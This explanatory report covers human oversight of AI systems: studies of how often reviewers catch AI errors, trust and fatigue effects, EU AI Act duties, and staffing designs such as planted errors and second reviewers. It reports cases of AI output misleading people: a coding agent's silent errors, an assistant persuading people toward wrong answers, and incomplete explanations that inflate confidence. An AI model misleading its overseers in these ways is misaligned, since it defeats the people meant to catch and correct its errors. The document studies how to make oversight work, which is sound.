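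This does not necessarily contradict the 36-programmer study. Each programmer judged at most ten assertions, so individual scores were imprecise and the study could easily have missed a modest link between experience and accuracy. The accuracy score also combined correct and incorrect assertions. If experienced programmers objected more readily, they would catch more of the incorrect assertions but also wrongly reject more of the correct ones.

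Experts in other fields miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts reviewed the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29 percent of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. Knowing the subject evidently does not make subtle errors easy to see. Even after disagreeing with the AI system, the experts rarely changed their own ratings.

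### Trust and reasoning style

Reviewers also differ in how readily they defer to an AI system. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed 65,840 answers from 1,621 people. Some had received AI advice with explanations but could not discuss it with the system. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Those with advice differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in how good their own judgement was.

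Riedl and Weidmann point out that a person's accuracy with AI should depend on how often the AI errs. In an invented example, one reviewer approves everything, while a more careful one catches and corrects 60 percent of errors but wrongly overrules 5 percent of sound answers. If the AI system gets 95 of 100 answers right, the reviewer who approves everything ends up with 95 correct answers and the careful one with about 93. If the system gets only 50 right, the careful reviewer ends up with about 77 and the other with 50. An employer who compared the two on overall accuracy using a very reliable system would therefore hire the one who catches no errors.

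The same paper suggests that testing candidates' own problem-solving would not be enough. Its main dataset covers 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with one of two older AI models. In the subgroup with the most precise scores, people's ability when working alone and their ability when working with AI correlated at .64. At least 38 percent of the variation in how well people worked with AI was independent of how well they worked alone. But working well with AI includes asking it good questions, so this does not measure how well people catch its errors.

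A general tendency to trust technology is an obvious trait to screen for, and it has a small effect on how well people catch errors. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people with a greater propensity to trust agreed with the AI system more often and were less likely to stick to their own correct judgement. Küper and colleagues found the same pattern. They report that trust in the system explained 21 percent of the variation in how well dermatologists resisted wrong advice, but their test statistic implies about 4 percent. The dermatologists also rated their trust after using the system, so a questionnaire before hiring would probably predict less. People who distrust the system also reject more of its correct advice.

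The results conflict on reasoning style. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy demanding thought, were best at resisting persuasion by an AI system or another person. But among the 223 dermatologists, need for cognition predicted neither trust nor reliance. An employer would therefore have little basis for screening candidates on this trait.

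Feedback had a clearer effect than any of these traits. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that was always right. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent. Most overseers get no feedback about the errors they approved.

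### Confidence as a guide to performance

Employers may not be able to rely on reviewers to recognize when a colleague should take a second look. In the coding-agent study, the programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent errors they missed. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they caught the error and 4.12 when they missed it. After they saw their first-round results, their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

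Kaufman and Murali likewise found that people's confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They also showed that an AI system can raise confidence without improving judgement. Some assertions came with a written explanation that left out one of the conditions in the code. People were more confident with these incomplete explanations than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99), but they were, if anything, less accurate (54 compared with 63 percent).

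Simply having an answer available seems to discourage doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer a question 36 percent of the time on their own but only 6 percent of the time when they could ask an AI system. People without access to advice also declined far more often in a second experiment, in which the AI's answers were always wrong.

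Asking reviewers how much they trust a particular output is not much better. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants on average trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

Confidence may be more informative when people report it before they see the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Those who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, as did those with more experience, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. A hiring test could record confidence before the advice appears, but relying less on the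 AI helps only when the AI is wrong.

### Fatigue, measured and assumed

Direct evidence on whether tired reviewers catch fewer AI errors is scarce. The closest human data concern time pressure and workload. Rosbach and colleagues had experts make estimates from images with AI assistance, and set a time limit for half of the images. The experts relied more on the AI's estimates when time was limited. In about 7 percent of cases, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger.

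*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the workload of programmers trying to understand code. The researchers think the programmers had to manage the assistant and check its output as well as read the code. Familiarity with the programming language made people more efficient when they worked alone but did not reduce the extra load from the AI. Hiring experts may therefore not prevent reviewers from tiring, although the experiment measured workload rather than missed errors. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* quotes a survey linking mental strain from AI use to more mistakes by employees, but a survey cannot show that the strain caused the mistakes.

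The coding-agent study provides a little evidence in the other direction. Heart and breathing measures from watches the programmers wore showed arousal gradually declining over the session, yet the programmers caught more silent errors in the second round than in the first. Feedback and practice apparently outweighed any effect of fatigue, at least over six short tasks. The measures also did not differ reliably between errors that people caught and errors they missed, so a supervisor could not have used them to decide whose work to recheck.

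Other work on fatigue in AI oversight does not measure tired people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a system to decide which cases to send to a human. The human is simulated, and their accuracy follows an assumed curve that rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. The simulation also assumes that cases handled by the AI take no effort from the human. It can show how to divide the work if people tire in this way, but it can't test whether people actually tire this way.

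In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose estimating how overloaded a submarine's operator is from the vessel's depth, recent manoeuvres and the number of nearby contacts. The system would then show the operator fewer low-value security alerts at busy times. They describe the link between these readings and the quality of human review as an untested hypothesis.

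Researchers could measure the effect of fatigue by having the same reviewers check AI outputs at the start and end of several shifts, with errors that are equally hard to catch. This would also show whether the best reviewers on one day are still the best on another.

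## Staffing an AI oversight role

Employers in the European Union will soon be legally required to assign competent people to oversee certain AI systems. The law gives little guidance on how to find such people or keep them attentive, so employers have to build their staffing programmes largely from methods other industries developed.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design each one so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

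The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, but deployers remain free to organise their own staff.

Neither article sets a vigilance test, a minimum detection rate or a limit on hours for people overseeing high-risk AI systems. European train drivers, by contrast, must pass an attention check to get a licence. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues ask in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, how technical standards could make the Act's duties clearer. Such standards, or the rules of a particular profession, may require more of overseers than the Act does.

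Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that regulators can easily enforce the requirement to be aware of automation bias. An inspector can check that staff have heard of the bias, but not that they will remember it when they are tired. Awareness may not be enough anyway. Programmers in the coding-agent experiment missed nearly half of the silent errors even after they had seen the agent mislead them.

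These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amending law also weakened a related duty on employers. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, they previously had to ensure AI literacy among their staff and must now support its development.

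### Self-control as a condition of oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risks: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, fitting intentions, and self-control. By self-control they mean the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping attention on the task. Severe lack of sleep can take this ability away, and so can a dull job. If watching a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, they regard the oversight as ineffective.

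This view also affects who is to blame for a missed error. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. If nobody could have stayed attentive in a job, it would make more sense to blame whoever designed the job than the person doing it. But baggage screeners in the same job differ widely in how much they catch, so a task that is too hard for a normal person may be manageable for some.

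*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. The conditions therefore no longer cover fatigue and boredom, though the paper addresses them later by recommending healthy working hours, enough time for each review, and occasional prompts or simulated anomalies to keep overseers alert.

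### Testing the arrangement instead of the person

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the Act should require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. It added that if overseers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. Article 14 contains no such requirement, but TechDispatch calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, and Langer and colleagues consider evaluation crucial because employers will have to improve oversight by trial and revision.

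A trial of this kind needs far less testing of each person than a certificate does, because it can pool results from many reviewers. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a new interface raises the share of errors caught from 70 to 80 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, the employer would need to test reviewers on about 290 errors with each interface. That would take 29 reviewers with ten errors each, or nearly 40 reviewers after allowing for differences between them.

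The trial has to include known errors, because agreement with the system doesn't show that an overseer is checking its output. TechDispatch cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The officers may have been approving whatever the system suggested, or they may have been checking carefully and the system was right about that often.

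### An example team

The rest of this staffing example uses assumed figures, since nobody appears to have published such data for a real oversight team. A company employs ten people to check an AI system's answers to customers. Each reviewer checks 200 answers a day. On average, reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

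### A hiring test that resembles the work

Applicants check a set of realistic answers, some of them wrong, on two different days. The test shows who can recognise errors in this kind of material and who objects to everything, but not who will still be reading carefully in their third month.

If the company hires the best-scoring quarter of applicants and the test has a validity of .20, the selection-gain formula gives .20 × 1.27 × 8, or about 2 percentage points. The .20 is a guess, set at about half the validity the X-ray test achieved with baggage screeners because a test for AI overseers has no comparable record. With a validity of .40, the gain would be about 4 points.

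The main drawbacks are that the company has to write good test items, replace them when they leak, and turn away some adequate applicants. With 40 applicants for ten jobs, it also has to mark 80 sittings.

### Errors planted in the daily queue

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, using threat image projection. If an overseer misses planted errors, the employer can offer a break, a different task or retraining.

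If 3 percent of the 200 daily items are planted errors, each reviewer gets six a day and 100 in about 17 working days. Under the assumptions above, a score based on 100 of them would have a reliability of about .75. Reaching .90 would take almost 300 planted errors, or about ten weeks of work. That is quick enough to decide who needs training or should check the most dangerous material.

Planted errors are much less useful for spotting a bad day. A reviewer who usually catches 70 percent of them will catch all six on only 12 percent of days, so a rule that requires a break after every miss would interrupt that reviewer on the other 88 percent. If the company acts only when someone misses at least four of the six, a reviewer working normally would still trigger the rule by chance on 7 percent of days. A reviewer whose catch rate dropped to 40 percent for a day would trigger it only 54 percent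 of the time, and mostly after much of the day's work was done.

Reviewers spend only 3 percent of their time on planted items, but someone has to write convincing errors, and the software must keep missed ones from reaching customers. If only 1 percent of real answers are wrong, the planted errors roughly quadruple the error rate reviewers see, so their scores will probably overstate how well they would do without planted errors.

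### A fitness check before the shift

A three-minute reaction test can detect some people who have had far too little sleep, but it can't detect boredom or a failure to understand the material. It suits an overseer who must stop a vehicle or a running AI agent within seconds, particularly at night. It would probably add little for the example team, who work by day at their own pace.

The test is cheap, but handling failures is not, because each time the employer needs someone to take over the shift and other work for the person who failed. A person who works 220 shifts a year would fail four or five times at the air ambulance company's pre-shift failure rate of about 2 percent.

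### Limits on volume and hours

A reviewer who spends six and a half hours a day reviewing 200 items has just under two minutes for each. Doubling the quota would leave less than one minute. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. TechDispatch gives the example of content moderators who have only seconds to judge each post.

Sending more items to a reviewer can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then got steadily worse. When the system sent all 125 actions for review, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it sent only the 64 percent of actions that looked riskiest. With a reviewer who stayed reliable for 50 reviews, 39 percent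 of dangerous actions got through under full review and 22 percent at the best setting, which sent 72 percent of all actions.

This result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan chose, as the paper acknowledges, and the simulation involved no human participants. The curve is also steep, whereas mammogram readers in England examined up to 200 cases without a comparable collapse in performance. The simulation is a good reason to measure when reviewers begin to tire, but it cannot be used to set a quota. Sharpe and colleagues note that there are no agreed, research-based limits on continuous monitoring.

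The example company could measure the effect itself. In 17 days, its ten reviewers together see about 1,000 planted errors. If half appear in the morning and half in the afternoon, the company can estimate the difference between morning and afternoon detection rates to within about 6 percentage points. It might find that reviewers need a break or easier work in the last hour.

Lower limits cost more because cutting the quota from 200 to 150 items would require 13 or 14 reviewers instead of ten. The company could instead check only a sample of the answers, but TechDispatch points out that sampling usually finds errors after the harm has happened, and customers whose cases aren't checked get no protection. Sampling more of the risky cases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

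Mitchell and colleagues observe that a fixed break, unlike a request to stop when tired, still works when the overseer's own judgement has deteriorated. Breaks do not detect anything, however.

### Rotation and practice without the AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, including between working with AI and working without it. Rotation can interrupt boredom, and unassisted work can preserve the knowledge reviewers need to recognise an error. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar case, comparing overseers to pilots who must regularly fly without the autopilot. It asks whether a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts could still sense what a contract leaves out.

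The loss of skill is plausible, but the article includes no measurements of overseers whose skills had declined. An employer could check by giving reviewers a few unassisted tasks each quarter and watching for a decline. If everyone in the example team spent one day in ten writing answers without the AI, the company would need about one more reviewer, though it would also get usable answers from those days. Rotation also slows measurement, because reviewers who spend half their time on other duties need 34 working days instead of 17 to encounter 100 planted errors.

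### A second reviewer

A second person can catch what the first one missed. TechDispatch describes two ways to arrange this. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both judge the item without knowing the other's decision, which reduces the influence of the first judgement on the second.

The AI Act already requires two overseers in one case. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. European or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

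If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9 percent (30 percent of 30 percent), so together they catch 91 percent. But some errors are hard for almost everyone to spot. Suppose that every reviewer misses the same 20 of every 100 errors, and that each independently catches 87.5 percent of the other 80. Each still catches 70 on average, but the two together catch only about 79.

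| Arrangement, under the assumptions above | Errors caught, of 100 | Extra reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, hired without the test | 70 | None |
| One reviewer, hired with the test | 72 | None |
| Two reviewers, unrelated misses | 91 | 100% |
| Two reviewers, 20 errors that neither can see | 79 | 100% |
| Second reviewer only for the riskiest fifth of items, which contain half the errors, unrelated misses | 80 or 81 | 20% |

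Adding a second reviewer helps much more than the hiring test, even when some errors are invisible to both reviewers, but it costs ten more salaries. Using a second reviewer only for the riskiest items achieves half the gain for a fifth of the cost, if the company can tell which items are risky. The hiring test is still worth keeping because it costs little and the company has to choose among its applicants somehow.

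However, the comparison overstates the benefit of a second reviewer because it leaves out false alarms. Suppose each person wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound answers. If an objection from either is enough, together they object to nearly 10 percent, and someone has to sort these out. According to signal detection formulas, a single reviewer who objected readily enough to raise that many false alarms would catch about 81 percent of errors. About half of the second reviewer's 21-point gain therefore comes from more objections. If the two tend to miss the same errors, one reviewer who objects more readily would do about as well as both. A company should try this before doubling its staff, though it may be hard to keep a reviewer that ready to object when errors are rare.

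Two people can also leave the work to each other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. Sharpe and colleagues add that each member of a team may expect a colleague or the AI itself to catch a failure, though they know of very little research on this. To test whether its reviewers err independently, the company can show both the same 100 planted errors and count how many both miss. If each misses about 30, then about 9 shared misses would suggest that their misses are unrelated, and close to 30 would mean that the second reviewer catches almost none of the errors the first misses.

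### Better people or a better job

Some researchers would put more effort into choosing and training overseers. Latscha and colleagues reached that conclusion about baggage screeners. The World Economic Forum article says overseers should demonstrate that they can override a system and should keep practising the underlying work.

Others would change the job. Sharpe and colleagues suspect that attention has biological limits that training and motivation cannot overcome, although they call this an open question. They argue that passively watching for rare failures is about the worst task to give a person, and that employers should divide the work between people and machines accordingly. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make overseers think at important moments, for example by having them record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

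In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, which is unsurprising in a task designed to allow only about 15 seconds per answer. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses, but the workshops do not show that these methods catch more errors. Someone who looks only where the AI is known to be weak will miss new kinds of mistakes.

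The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what an employer can do with them. People can differ greatly in how many errors they catch even when a hiring test is a poor predictor of who will catch the most. A test with a validity of .20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in performance. Redesigning the job can help the people already in it without any need to predict who will do well, but only if the new design works, and few studies of AI oversight have tested that by measuring errors caught. Sharpe and colleagues call for experiments that compare selection and redesign in the same simulated job. Until someone runs them, it makes sense to fix an obviously bad job first, because even strong candidates will struggle with 15 seconds per answer, and then use planted errors to learn who is good at it.

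Neither approach helps if overseers notice a problem but don't act on it. TechDispatch describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants did not tend to prefer an AI system's fair recommendations to its unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Attention and sleep disorders

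A vigilance test is likely to reject people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, narcolepsy or untreated sleep apnoea more often than other applicants. Sometimes the rejected applicant would indeed have struggled in the job. But many people with these conditions might do well in work that lets them set their own pace, take breaks and avoid nights.

A weak test can exclude many applicants with a particular condition for very little benefit. Suppose these applicants score half a standard deviation lower than others on average. If the company accepts the top quarter of applicants, only about 12 percent of those with the condition will pass. If the test has a validity of .20 and catch rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, their lower scores predict a catch rate only 0.8 percentage points lower.

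A reaction-time test would penalise applicants for slow responses that make no difference when checking written answers. A sample of the work is fairer, especially if applicants can take the same breaks they would have in the job. Disability law may also require adjustments, so an employer should get legal advice before setting a cut-off. For fitness checks, comparing people with their own usual scores avoids failing someone every day for being slower than colleagues. The employer needs to know whether the person can do the shift, which does not require a diagnosis.

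Changes to the job help even people who would rather not disclose a condition. For example, if everyone can pause the queue, nobody has to explain why they need to.

### The effects of being watched

Planted errors, gaze cameras and records of how long people spend on each item are forms of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer may collect such data to support oversight and later use it to judge performance. They also warn that people adapt to whatever the employer measures. If managers flag short review times, a reviewer can leave each item open for two minutes while reading something else.

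Some of these records are also poor evidence of neglect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who speed up while approving as much as before. But mammogram readers also sped up without a clear drop in the cancers they found, so a faster reviewer may just have settled into the work. Planted errors are better evidence because they show whether the reviewer caught them.

Feeling accountable can make overseers more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues note that it can also cause stress and discourage overrides. If rejecting an answer requires a written report and approving it takes one click, a tired reviewer has an incentive to approve. The company could ask for a short reason in both cases, or check a random sample of approvals as closely as it checks rejections.

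For the example team, the company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, how often it does so and what happens to the scores. It should also decide in advance to respond to a low score with help first, and to test a reviewer on several hundred planted errors before moving them out of the job. Gaze cameras, which are easier to justify in a test vehicle, would add little here.
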